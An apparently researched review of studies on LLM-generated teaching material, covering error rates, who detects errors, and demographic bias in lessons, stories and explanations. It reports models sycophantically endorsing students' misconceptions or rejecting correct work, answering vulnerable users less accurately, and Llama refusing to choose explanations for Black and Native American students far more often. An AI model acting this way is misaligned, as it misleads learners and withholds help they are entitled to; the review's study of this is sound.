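Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation*, added automatic checks before the teacher saw a problem. GPT-4o wrote each problem, then used four other sets of instructions to check its maths, realism, reading level and fit with students' lives. If a check failed, the system revised the problem, up to five times. Eight teachers made 212 problems this way and accepted 166 unchanged. They reported no mathematical errors in the final versions.

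The system turned one problem about circles into a general problem about proportions, and the teacher had to write "please make it about circles". The maths was sound, but students solving that version would not have practised anything about circles. In 18 of 422 sets of student comments, students said the maths was unclear. The average reading level also rose from about fourth grade in the original problems to between sixth and seventh, possibly because the prompt specified seventh-grade students.

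The absence of reported errors is encouraging, but it depends on what the teachers noticed, and earlier research suggests that teachers can struggle to find mistakes in LLM-written problems. The team has since moved the system to GPT-5.2 but has not yet reported how often that version makes errors.

### Older figures and missing ones

Early error rates were often much higher. Jia and colleagues found in 2024 that 23.5% of feedback from GPT-3.5 contained hallucinations, even with a carefully written prompt (cited in Ippisch and colleagues). The same year, Wan and Chen's experts judged that a third of the LLM feedback they read needed major revision or a complete rewrite (cited in Herklotz and colleagues).

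Newer models probably make fewer errors on the same task, but these studies can't show by how much, because no two of them used both the same task and the same definition of an error. The rates of 23.5% for GPT-3.5, 7% for GPT-4 and 10.1% for the much newer models in EduWild are therefore not evidence that models improved and then got worse. The Munich system had an official solution for every task, while the EduWild chatbots had to answer whatever a user typed.

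None of these studies counted errors in lesson plans or history worksheets. Maths problems adapted from a published curriculum are an easier case, because the model starts from a problem that somebody has already checked. A teacher who asks for a worksheet on the founding of a local school gives the model no such starting point, and Kalai and colleagues' mathematical result predicts the most errors on rarely recorded facts like these. The true error rate for such worksheets could be well above 10%, but it can't be inferred from the maths figures.

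Schools usually can't get the answer from the companies either. Apfel, in *Study*, reports that EdReports, a US non-profit that reviews teaching materials, looked at ten vendors that had added AI features to their products. Only one included outside evidence that those features improved learning. Vendors also update the AI, so a school that tested a worksheet tool in September might be using a different model by November without knowing it.

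## Which students lose most from the errors?

An error in generated material harms students who read it, believe it and never hear a correction. Each of these is more likely for some students than for others.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot makes 5 errors in every 100 answers, and two groups of students, A and B, each read 100 answers. Group A notices 30% of the errors and misses 3.5, while Group B notices 10% and misses 4.5. Group A notices three times as many errors, but Group B misses only about 29% more, because both groups miss most of them.

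How much students use the chatbot can matter more than how observant they are. If Group B read 200 answers, it would miss 9 errors. Later correction can also widen the gap. If a teacher or parent caught half of the errors Group A missed and none of those Group B missed, the groups would be left with 1.75 and 4.5 errors. A chatbot that made 2.5 errors per 100 answers would halve all these numbers, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same.

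Some students probably encounter more errors than others, as those who struggled with the Munich exam did. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) placed a short biography of the user before each question in two tests, one of which used science exam questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little formal education or a non-native speaker of English, and accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both. These models are several generations old. Few students type a biography, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have the same details.

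### Who notices an error

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, read an online textbook and search the web. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

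Participants had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who met errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Some people may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the share of errors noticed could be higher than 15%. But the lower accuracy suggests that most people who met an error believed it.

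Practice accuracy fell further among women and among people who knew less statistics beforehand. Different groups, non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots, were less likely to report errors. A school that relied on error reports would therefore hear less from some students, and could not tell from the reports whose work had suffered most.

It is unclear why women's scores fell further. They may have relied more on the chatbot's answers, or errors may have hurt their confidence more. Li and colleagues found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy (their belief that they can succeed at a task), but that finding covers the participants as a whole. The groups also weren't randomly assigned, so the result for non-native speakers may reflect something else, such as schooling in another country.

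Interviews and surveys suggest that many people missed errors because they checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help someone who knows little or has the wrong idea. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better because it sounded confident. People who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often. A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, though the effects on learning were mixed.

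Errors that nobody planted can be just as hard to find. In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students examined an answer by ChatGPT o1 that contained three mistakes. Eleven found all three and seven found none, even though the exercise was to find mistakes. One student solved the problem before looking at the chatbot's answer, got the same wrong result, and then didn't know how to proceed.

Students may also be overconfident about their ability to spot errors. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Boston University engineering course, 84% agreed at the end of the spring 2026 semester that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct, but nobody tested whether they could. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that computer engineering students mostly caught hallucinations in coding and technical topics,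 which they knew well. Students who notice errors mainly in their strong subjects may conclude that the chatbot is more reliable in their weak ones.

### Does knowing more protect a student?

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a randomised trial, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) gave 252 learners twelve maths problems. One group received accurate LLM-generated feedback, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received none. Learners answered the same test questions before and after, and the researchers measured how much their scores rose.

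Learners with accurate feedback gained significantly more than learners with none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. The researchers suggest that the learners given wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. This group did spend more time and report more confusion than learners without feedback.

The group that saw errors half the time had no reported significant gain. Occasional errors might be harder to notice than constant ones, and students are more likely to get occasional errors from real chatbots, which seem to be right most of the time. However, the lack of a significant gain doesn't prove that this group learned less than the other two.

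Learners who knew more were better at recognising faulty feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge didn't significantly change how the feedback affected their learning gains. This seems to conflict with the statistics experiment, where people who knew less lost more, but the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues measured answers to practice problems while people still had the chatbot's errors in front of them, and Steinbach and colleagues measured improvement on a test afterwards. Steinbach and colleagues also used the first test both to measure prior knowledge and to calculate the gain, and a learner who starts with a high score has less room to improve.

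Students who know more can also have more to lose from the errors. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) showed master's students in Germany GPT-4o's answers and explanations, some of them wrong, during multiple-choice tests.

| Course | GPT-4o's own score | Students shown its answers | Two groups without them |
|---|---|---|---|
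| Visual data analysis | 90% | 85% | 79% and 81% |
| Computer vision | 84% | 86% | 91% and 95% |

In both courses, the students who saw the answers scored closer to GPT-4o than the students who didn't. That helped where the chatbot did better than the students and hurt where it did worse. The evidence is weak, because the groups had only 9 to 16 members and the main test found no significant differences. But the pattern makes sense. A student who would have got a question wrong anyway loses no marks on it when the chatbot is wrong too, though they miss the chance to be corrected.

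### When the student is already mistaken

Students often ask a chatbot to confirm an answer they already have, and sycophancy makes the reply depend on whether that answer is right. *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) measured this effect in five OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Each model answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including history, maths and law. It answered each question five times, once with no hint and once each with a simulated student who suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, hesitated between the right answer and a wrong one, or hesitated between two wrong ones.

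The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was right 68% of the time without a hint. Its accuracy rose by as much as 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by as much as 15 points when the student mentioned only wrong ones. So on the same questions, a student who had the right answer in mind could get a correct reply about 83% of the time, and one who was mistaken only about 53% of the time. For GPT-4o, the gap between the two cases was about 8 points. Suggestions affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4.1 was newer and generally more capable.

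Arvin also checked whether the models were moving towards the student's suggestion or just becoming less stable. Across the conditions with a hint, GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned on 18.8% of questions and to some other option on 2.8%. The figures for GPT-4o were 4.4% and 2.6%.

Students who start with a mistaken belief are more likely to get a wrong reply, and because it agrees with them, they have little reason to check it. Students who guessed correctly get more accurate replies, though they need them less. Cost may add to the inequality, because OpenAI sometimes gave users without a subscription the smaller models, which were more easily swayed.

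In the experiment, the models could reply only with a single letter, so they couldn't explain the topic or ask the student to reconsider. Earlier research found that about 6.5% of the answers marked as correct in this set of questions are wrong. Newer models have since been tested for the same tendency in different ways.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested AI tutors with simulated students who stated a misconception, then pushed back after the tutor's first reply. The students claimed that their notes agreed with them, asked not to be told they were wrong, or defended the mistake with advanced jargon. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or glossed over the misconception in about 14% of cases. When students used jargon, Claude gave way 27% of the time if the student sounded unsure and 12–14% of the time if the student sounded more confident.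 These rates depend heavily on who judges the replies. GPT-5.2, as a judge, flagged no such failures in its own replies, and the researchers settled the disputed cases themselves.

The pressure can also hurt students who are right but doubt themselves. Apostolakis and colleagues tested 13 models on problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up many bridges and roofs. A simulated student gave a correct solution, insisted it was wrong and asked where the mistake was. The models rejected the correct work on 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of the problems they had solved themselves. The student's message was forceful, citing friends, a professor and the answer key, and the researchers didn't test a neutral question about correct work. Students whose schools or families can't pay for the more reliable models could get worse feedback on the same solution.

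When the simulated student handed in flawed work and asked only whether it was correct, every model found at least 90% of the errors. In *TutorGym* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models did no better than chance at identifying students' incorrect steps. The gap may overstate the improvement, because the tasks were different and the truss solutions were neatly typed, with one error in each.

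In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children shared their screens with Gemini while solving tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. The researchers coded 1,170 classroom cases. Of these, 555 contained a mistake, and Gemini missed it in 371, or two thirds. For example, it told one child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. Only children who had made a mistake could lose out in this way, so those who make the most mistakes lose the most.

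### Recovery, and how far this applies to schools

A student who starts badly with a chatbot may not recover quickly. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which 182 university students used ChatGPT-4 on quiz questions in autumn 2023. The students relied on it little overall, but those who used it in unhelpful ways often kept doing so on later questions. Mishra argues in *The Yes-Bot Problem* that errors can also accumulate within a conversation, as a student builds on a mistaken reply and the chatbot elaborates on it. That is plausible, but single-question experiments such as Arvin's can't test it.

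The measured losses would also be smaller in ordinary use. Participants in the statistics experiment met errors that bore directly on their practice problems. If a real chatbot made such errors on 5% of a student's problems, and accuracy on those problems fell from about 63% to about 28%, the student's overall accuracy would fall by less than two percentage points. The loss would be larger for a group that met more errors or lost more accuracy on each one, and larger still if a misunderstood idea caused trouble in later topics. Neither the statistics experiment nor the maths trial followed learners long enough to test for such later effects.

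Most of the evidence on who loses comes from adults. AI for Education's *The AI Confidence Trap* describes a French study in which 63 middle-school students used ChatGPT for six science tasks. Of the answers that experts considered low-quality, the students rated 71.4% as clear and useful, and only 22% of the students asked any follow-up questions. This suggests that younger students are at least as exposed as adults, but low quality covers more than factual error, and the figures don't compare groups of students.

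Warning children that a tutor can make mistakes can lead them to ask for more help. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, told some of 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo that their maths tutor, a cartoon fox, could make mistakes. Those students asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 among students told only to read the fox's messages carefully. But the fox ran on fixed rules and made no mistakes, so the study didn't test whether the warning helped students catch errors. Class cancellations also kept many students from taking the final test, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra hints had helped anyone learn.

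## Who appears in generated lessons, and who is left out?

Two large studies gave chatbots ordinary requests that described no particular student, to test whether the generated material leaves people out or portrays them badly. The requests were for civics lessons in one study and for short stories, many of them about school, in the other.

### Civics lessons

Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, collected 310 lesson plans from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft Copilot in August 2024. The plans covered the 53 standards in Massachusetts' eighth-grade civics curriculum. The researchers first asked ten local history teachers what prompts they would type. Most wrote short, broad requests, and only two said they would ask for a revision. So the researchers used two short prompts for each standard, requesting "a lesson plan" in one and "a highly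 interactive lesson plan" in the other, without requesting diverse content or demanding tasks.

The researchers rated each of the plans' 2,230 activities on two scales. Bloom's taxonomy, a standard ranking of thinking skills, goes from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. The other scale, by the education scholar James Banks, has four levels of multicultural content. At the lowest, a lesson mentions a notable person or a holiday, though an activity that only mentioned "civil rights" scored nothing. At the second, a lesson adds diverse content but leaves the main story unchanged. At the third, students see events as excluded groups experienced them, and at the fourth they act on a social problem.

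Only 10% of the activities involved analysing, evaluating or creating, and 45% required students only to remember something. On Banks' scale of multicultural content, 94% had none. Nearly all the others were at the second level, one reached the third and none reached the fourth. One ChatGPT plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability included no activist for women's or disability rights and omitted the Americans with Disabilities Act. Common Sense Media's testers also found stereotyped or sanitised lessons.

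The 94% figure overstates the gap because it counts warm-ups and closing reflections as activities. Klein (2025) reports in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans* that 23% to 27% of the plans, depending on the chatbot, had at least one activity with multicultural content. Trust told Klein that the shares may be lower in other states. These activities appeared almost only under standards about diverse groups, and Massachusetts has more of those than many states do. The chatbots seem to have included multicultural content mainly when the name of the standard called for it. For example, a plan on the Declaration of Independence paired it with Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* and had nothing by Abigail Adams or the Black poet Phillis Wheatley.

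Many students might also not reach the harder tasks. In Gemini's plans, 85% of the homework and extension activities involved higher-order thinking, compared with 9% of the activities for class time. If teachers keep extension work for students who finish early, slower students will mostly get tasks that involve remembering. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson cut the share of remembering in Gemini's plans from 61% to 43%, but it was replaced by understanding and applying rather than higher-order thinking.

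The ratings depend on the researchers' judgement. Two of them rated the plans, the other two checked the ratings, and they discussed disagreements until they agreed. They didn't rate any teacher-written plans for the same standards. Newer versions have since replaced the models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the study.

### Star students and struggling students

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Evan Shieh of the Young Data Scientists League and three university researchers generated 500,000 stories between August and November 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Fifteen of their 50 scenarios were set in school, each in a different subject. Each school scenario had two prompts, one asking for a story about a student who excels and the other for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, so there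 were 75,000 stories about a star student helping a struggling one.

No prompt gave a name, race or gender. The researchers inferred race from first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters who reported their own race. This table shows how often some common names appeared in the school stories, across all five models.

| Name | Group most associated with it | Excels alone | Star student | Struggling student |
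|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | White | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | Latina | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | Latino | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | Black | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya | Asian | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in about 18% of the 75,000 stories, and she had that role 37 times as often as she was the star. Amari and Priya were exceptions, but all of their star roles came from PaLM 2. Gender followed a different pattern from race, as girls were more often the stars, and white girls were about four times as likely to be the star as the struggling student.

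Some published ratios are much larger. In Claude 2.0's school stories, Latino boys were about 1,300 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star student. Ratios this large are unstable because the star counts are so small. According to the 2025 summary of *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Claude 2.0 made "Juan" a struggling student 1,380 times and a star once, so a second star role would have halved the ratio. The direction of the bias is clear, but its exact size isn't very meaningful.

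The researchers describe three harms, the first of which they call omission. Faye-Marie Vassel, one of the four researchers, calls it erasure in Stanford HAI's *How Harmful Are AI’s Biases on Diverse Student Populations?* (2024). In the stories about a single student, white characters appeared about 1.25 times as often in the median model as their share of the US population would predict. Native Americans hardly appeared, and Vassel says that when they did, they were usually the topic of a lesson and rarely the learner. A count based on names would miss a Native American student called John, but the researchers also searched for the names of Native nations and found few mentions.

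The second harm is subordination, which means giving people from some groups the weaker role, as with Maria and Juan. The third is stereotyping. In one Claude 2.0 story, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. In a ChatGPT 4 story, the struggling engineering student is a "cantankerous" Ahmed from Cairo.

The wording of the prompts may have contributed to this. The phrase "an American star student who mentors a struggling student" could suggest that the second student isn't American. But Maria was also rare in the stories about a single student, which have no such contrast.

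### Newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun the star-and-struggler prompts on current models. The closest study is *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed about 650,000 stories in ten languages from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt gave one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The researchers then looked for other traits that appeared at least twice as often as usual when the prompt included that fact. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated these associations, and the researchers classed those with a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 as harmful.

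Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, and the more capable models did no better. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to jobs in finance. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated, which resembles the earlier result for Maria. These figures count kinds of association, so they don't show how often a reader would see one, and the study wasn't about school.

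Gender gaps look smaller than ethnic gaps in recent tests. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gender difference of about 2% in stories about occupations, but ethnic differences above 10%. Dolunay and Arpalıklı (2026), in *Who is feared and who is protected?*, compared GPT-5.6's texts about male and female migrants and found no significant difference on their seven main measures, though they had too few texts to rule out a difference.

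In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories for a son or a daughter. The stories for sons used 8.5% more words about agency, such as leading and achieving, a difference of less than half a word in a 150-word story. One possible reason models do better on gender is that developers have worked on it longer. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked models to rate the associations, the models were stricter than people about gender and more lenient about immigration, education and income.

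Current models may no longer default to characters called Sarah and Maria. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that frontier models, given little direction, draw on a narrow set of names, places and jobs, such as a lighthouse keeper called Elias. He is rare in books and on the web, so a model's defaults don't always follow what is common in its training text. But some old defaults persist. Writers who tried the storytelling tool described in *Fabula* (2026) reported that characters they had deliberately left undescribed came out white and middle class.

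Material that includes more groups can still portray them wrongly. In *TALES* (2025), people from the communities portrayed read 540 generated stories about Indian cultures and found misrepresentations in 88% of them. Misrepresentations were more common in the stories written in Indian languages. A teacher in Leeds who asks for a story about a family in Tamil Nadu may be unable to tell which details are wrong.

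### Does it affect students?

None of these portrayal studies tested the effect on students. Vassel told Stanford HAI that such stories can harm students' sense of belonging, and the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *AI is not neutral* says the stereotypes "can directly impact student performance". Both claims refer to the same 500,000 stories, which the researchers never gave to students.

The argument for harm relies on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test after being reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. *Laissez-Faire Harms* cites experiments with women in maths classes and with Black and Latino students. Some experiments on stereotypes reminded people with lists of words such as "doll", "lipstick" and "pink". One struggling character named Maria in a worksheet is probably a weaker reminder than a list like that, though a student might meet her many times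 in a year. Several large attempts to replicate stereotype threat have found little or no effect, so we can't assume that these portrayals lower marks.

Suchdev argues in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* that word problems with familiar names, foods and currencies may leave students more attention for the maths, but that clumsy adaptation could make the problems harder. In *EDUMATH*, Christ, Molitz and colleagues (2025) found that students did about as well on generated problems that matched their interests as on problems written by people, and preferred the generated ones. If matching a student's identity works the same way, it would affect how students feel about the work more than how well they do. That is a guess, because an interest in football is very different from ethnicity.

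Omitting content affects students more directly. The lesson plans on citizens' rights that Trust and colleagues collected didn't mention that Indigenous Americans gained citizenship only in 1924. No student can learn that from these plans, including those who see themselves in every example.

### Don't textbooks have the same gaps?

Maloy told Klein that students taught from the generated plans would be "just getting a conventional textbook represented in a different way". Walkington and colleagues cite an analysis that found cultural bias in the names, pictures, gender roles and activities in maths textbooks, and point out that LLMs learn from large collections of similar maths problems.

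Many teachers don't use a textbook for every lesson. Trust and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of US history teachers used material from Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell lessons to each other. Earlier studies found that its civics lessons also ignored marginalised groups, so a generated plan may replace a lesson that was no better. Nobody can tell whether switching to a chatbot makes civics lessons narrower without ratings of textbooks or purchased lessons for the same 53 standards.

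Critics can reply that generated material is more uniform. *Can Large Language Models Match Human Diversity in Educational Content Generation?* compared maths problems and essay feedback from several models with human-written sets. The generated items were on average 67–81% more alike in their wording, and asking for variety mostly changed the surface of the text. The later version, *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), concludes that models don't match the range of tasks in human-written material. Neither version counted who appears in the problems. Gemini's civics plans were also repetitive, with the same activity (invent a hypothetical case and analyse it) in 15 of them.

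Every class in a district may use the same textbook for years, so uniformity alone isn't a decisive objection. But a committee can read a textbook before the district buys it and choose another publisher's if necessary, whereas it can't read worksheets that don't exist yet. Changing chatbots may not help much either, since a quarter of the harmful associations in the StereoTales experiment appeared in at least half of the 23 models. The scale of the problem is still limited, because teachers in England planned most of their lessons without AI in late 2025.

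Lessons from a chatbot are easier to change than those in a printed book. A teacher who notices that a civil rights lesson omits Frederick Douglass can ask the chatbot to include him and have a new plan in seconds. But this depends on the teacher noticing the omission. Trust and colleagues cite research in which teachers who adapted lessons they had found online mostly did so to suit their students' abilities and keep them engaged, not to make the content more diverse.

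## Do lessons and explanations change when the model is told who the student is?

Adding a few words about a student to a prompt can change the explanation or lesson plan an LLM writes, even when those words give no evidence of the student's ability. The Stanford experiment found the same for essay feedback. In explanations and tutoring, researchers have found larger changes for income, disability and first language than for race or gender. The average changes are mostly small, and it is harder to establish whether they leave students worse off. All the evidence comes from audits with invented students. The newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, from 2025, so the audits don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

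### Choosing an explanation and writing one

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) gave nine models two tasks in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*. In the ranking task, a model received one detail about a student and picked the most suitable of several ready-made explanations of a topic at different levels of difficulty. In the generation task, it wrote its own explanation. The researchers collected more than 17,000 ready-made explanations, from news stories for English learners to competition maths problems with solutions. The student details covered 27 characteristics, such as "low-income" and "neurodivergent", in six categories: race, sex, disability, religion, national origin and income. The researchers ran every test only on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

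The prompt told each model to match the explanation to its estimate of the student's abilities. When the prompt described the student only as "low-income", the model had to guess from that or ignore the instruction. A teacher who mentions a student's background without asking for a tailored text might see smaller differences.

In the ranking task, the student's group affected the choice in all six categories, but not always in the direction a stereotype would predict. GPT-4o picked easier news stories for female students than for male students, and harder stories for physically disabled or neurodivergent students than for able-bodied or neurotypical students. When GPT-4o wrote the explanations itself, disabled students got simpler ones. Gemini's and Llama's choices ran against the stereotypes in every category, but the explanations that all three models wrote matched the stereotypes for disability,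 income and national origin. A school could therefore see opposite biases from the same model, depending on whether its product picks texts from a library or writes new ones.

The written explanations also differed in content. When explaining exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student the example of swapping apples for oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might be involved in international business. It suggested that a Hispanic student might have a personal connection to border security, but did not suggest this for any other ethnic group. All the models often answered in Spanish when the student was Hispanic, even though the prompt was in English. That could help a student who has just arrived from a Spanish-speaking country, but a Hispanic student who grew up speaking English might not understand the answer.

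Llama refused to pick any explanation more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students and less than 20% of the time for everyone else. Training meant to prevent discrimination may have caused these refusals, but a student whose app refused would get no explanation. Weissburg and colleagues left the refusals out of their bias scores, so the scores don't reflect this difference.

### What a grade level measures

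To compare the written explanations, the researchers averaged three readability formulas, which convert features of a text into a US school grade. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which dates from 1975:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or about grade 9.9. With 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word, the score falls to about 5.6. A teacher could lower the score this way by splitting long sentences and replacing "subsequently" with "then", without changing the mathematics being taught.

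The other two formulas also use sentence length and word length, and all three gave nearly the same results, so averaging them adds little information. They do detect real differences, since the explanations scored at about grade 7 when the prompt described the student as a child, about 13 for a college student and about 20 for an expert. But the formulas suit ordinary prose better than worked solutions, because equations and bullet points often have no full stop, and a program may count several lines as one very long sentence.

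### How large are the gaps?

Gupta and colleagues report gaps as differences in grade level, which makes them easier to judge. They wrote 100 student descriptions each for India and the United States. Each description combined several details, such as income, disability, gender, type of college and home area, plus caste and language of schooling for India and race for the United States. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B then explained maths problems and questions from India's engineering entrance exam for these students.

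This table shows some average results for GPT-4o-mini on the entrance-exam questions.

| Comparison | Average grade levels | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low income, India | 11.11 and 10.68 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| High and low income, US | 11.23 and 10.62 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Able-bodied and disabled, US | 11.33 and 10.57 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Here one standard deviation is about two grade levels. On the Flesch-Kincaid formula alone, a gap of 0.43 grades amounts to about one extra word per sentence, which few students would notice in a single explanation.

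Across all models and tasks, the significant effects of income ranged from d = 0.21 to d = 0.81. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen explanation for a high-income student would be harder than one for a low-income student about 56% of the time at d = 0.21 and about 72% of the time at d = 0.81, compared with 50% if income made no difference. The 0.81 came from Qwen choosing maths problems while playing the student. The income gap was nearly twice as large in that role as when Qwen played the teacher, a role closer to how a school would use it.

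The gap between the most privileged and the most marginalised students reached 2.55 grade levels. Gupta and colleagues conclude that several disadvantages together have a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest, which is plausible. In one comparison, high-income students at an IIT, one of India's elite engineering institutes, got explanations 1.15 grades harder than low-income students at state colleges. But there were about 5,000 possible combinations of details for each country and only 100 descriptions, so few students shared a combination. The largest of many gaps between small groups is partly luck, so a new test would probably find a gap smaller than 2.55.

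Race, caste and gender had no significant effect in most conditions. On one set of maths problems, however, GPT-4o gave simpler explanations to students described as partly Hispanic than to white students. Weissburg and colleagues also found the least bias for race and sex. Disability had a larger effect, but the direction depended on the model. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote simpler explanations for disabled students, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote harder ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-20B's result to its training, which focused on mathematical reasoning, though they didn't vary the training to check.

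### Does a simpler explanation hurt the student?

Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level is best for learning, but they print two of Qwen's explanations of the same circuit problem. The one for a high-income, able-bodied man at an IIT scored at grade 18.7. The one for a disabled, low-income man at a state college, from a rural area and one of India's officially disadvantaged tribes, scored at grade 8.4. The simpler explanation defined the lamp, the capacitor and the phase angle before starting on the solution. A student who had forgotten what a phase angle is might well prefer it.

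However, the simpler explanation ended before giving the answer, because the researchers had capped every reply at 512 tokens and the basics took up all of them. An ordinary chatbot with a higher limit might have finished, giving the student a longer but complete explanation.

Both explanations also contain the same physics mistake, which the readability score can't detect. In each, the model subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 volts to get 100 volts across the capacitor. In this alternating-current circuit, the lamp and capacitor voltages peak at different times, so they don't simply add up to the supply voltage. The correct figure is about 173 volts. The harder explanation still reached the correct angle because its last step didn't use the wrong figure.

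The ranking task with maths problems is better evidence that a model withholds content, because its five levels differ in the mathematics and not only in the wording. A low-income student who gets a level 2 problem practises easier algebra than a richer classmate who gets level 3. Weissburg and colleagues found the same kinds of bias in this task as with news stories, including GPT-4o's tendency to choose harder material for disabled students. They count a difference in either direction as harmful, since work that is too hard can hold a student back as much as work that is too easy.

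Low-income students have lower reading scores on average, which could make a simpler text a reasonable first guess, but that guess would be wrong for many students. Neither of these audits gave the models test results to use instead. An audit that described two students with the same reading score but different incomes would show whether income still matters when the model has better evidence.

### Why some bias scores can't fall to zero

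Weissburg and colleagues summarise their results with two scores, mean absolute bias (MAB) and maximum difference bias (MDB). Both start from each group's average difficulty, F, which is a grade level in the generation task and a chosen level in the ranking task. The researchers convert it into a standardised score, z, within its category:

z = (F for the group − average F in the category) ÷ standard deviation of F in the category

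MAB = average of |z| over the groups in the category

MDB = highest z − lowest z

The vertical bars mean that minus signs are dropped. MAB therefore measures how far a typical group is from the average, and MDB measures the distance between the two most extreme groups. MAB was highest for income, and MDB was highest for income and disability.

Dividing by the standard deviation hides how large the differences between groups are. Suppose a category has two groups whose explanations average grades 10.0 and 10.2. The category average is 10.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the z scores are −1 and +1, which gives an MAB of 1 and an MDB of 2. Averages of grades 8 and 12 would give the same scores. The scores also stay well above zero when a model has no bias, because chance makes the groups' averages differ a little and dividing by their small spread magnifies the differences. If the averages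 varied by chance along a bell curve, MAB would be about 0.8.

This applies to the formula as published. If the researchers instead calculated the spread across individual explanations, the scores would depend on the size of the gaps, as they should. The Friedman test, which checks whether the same groups come out higher on topic after topic, provides better evidence that the differences aren't just chance. It gave a clear result in nearly every case, but it doesn't measure how large the differences are.

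Gupta and colleagues also use the names MAB and MDB, but in their results table the two numbers for each category differ only in sign, whereas under the formulas above MDB is always at least twice MAB. Their figures seem to be one group's distance from the average, measured in grade levels, so readers can't compare them with the earlier scores.

### A tutor that can see the student's work

In a tutoring conversation, unlike in a single written explanation, the model can find out what the student knows. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) had five LLM tutors teach 907 maths problems and up to 500 problems each in physics and chemistry. The student was another LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, playing an eighth or ninth grader with little motivation. Each tutor's prompt contained one of nine descriptions of the student: female or male, native-born or immigrant, a native speaker of English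 or not, and low-income, middle-class or high-income. The simulated student's prompt never changed, so any consistent difference between descriptions came from the tutor.

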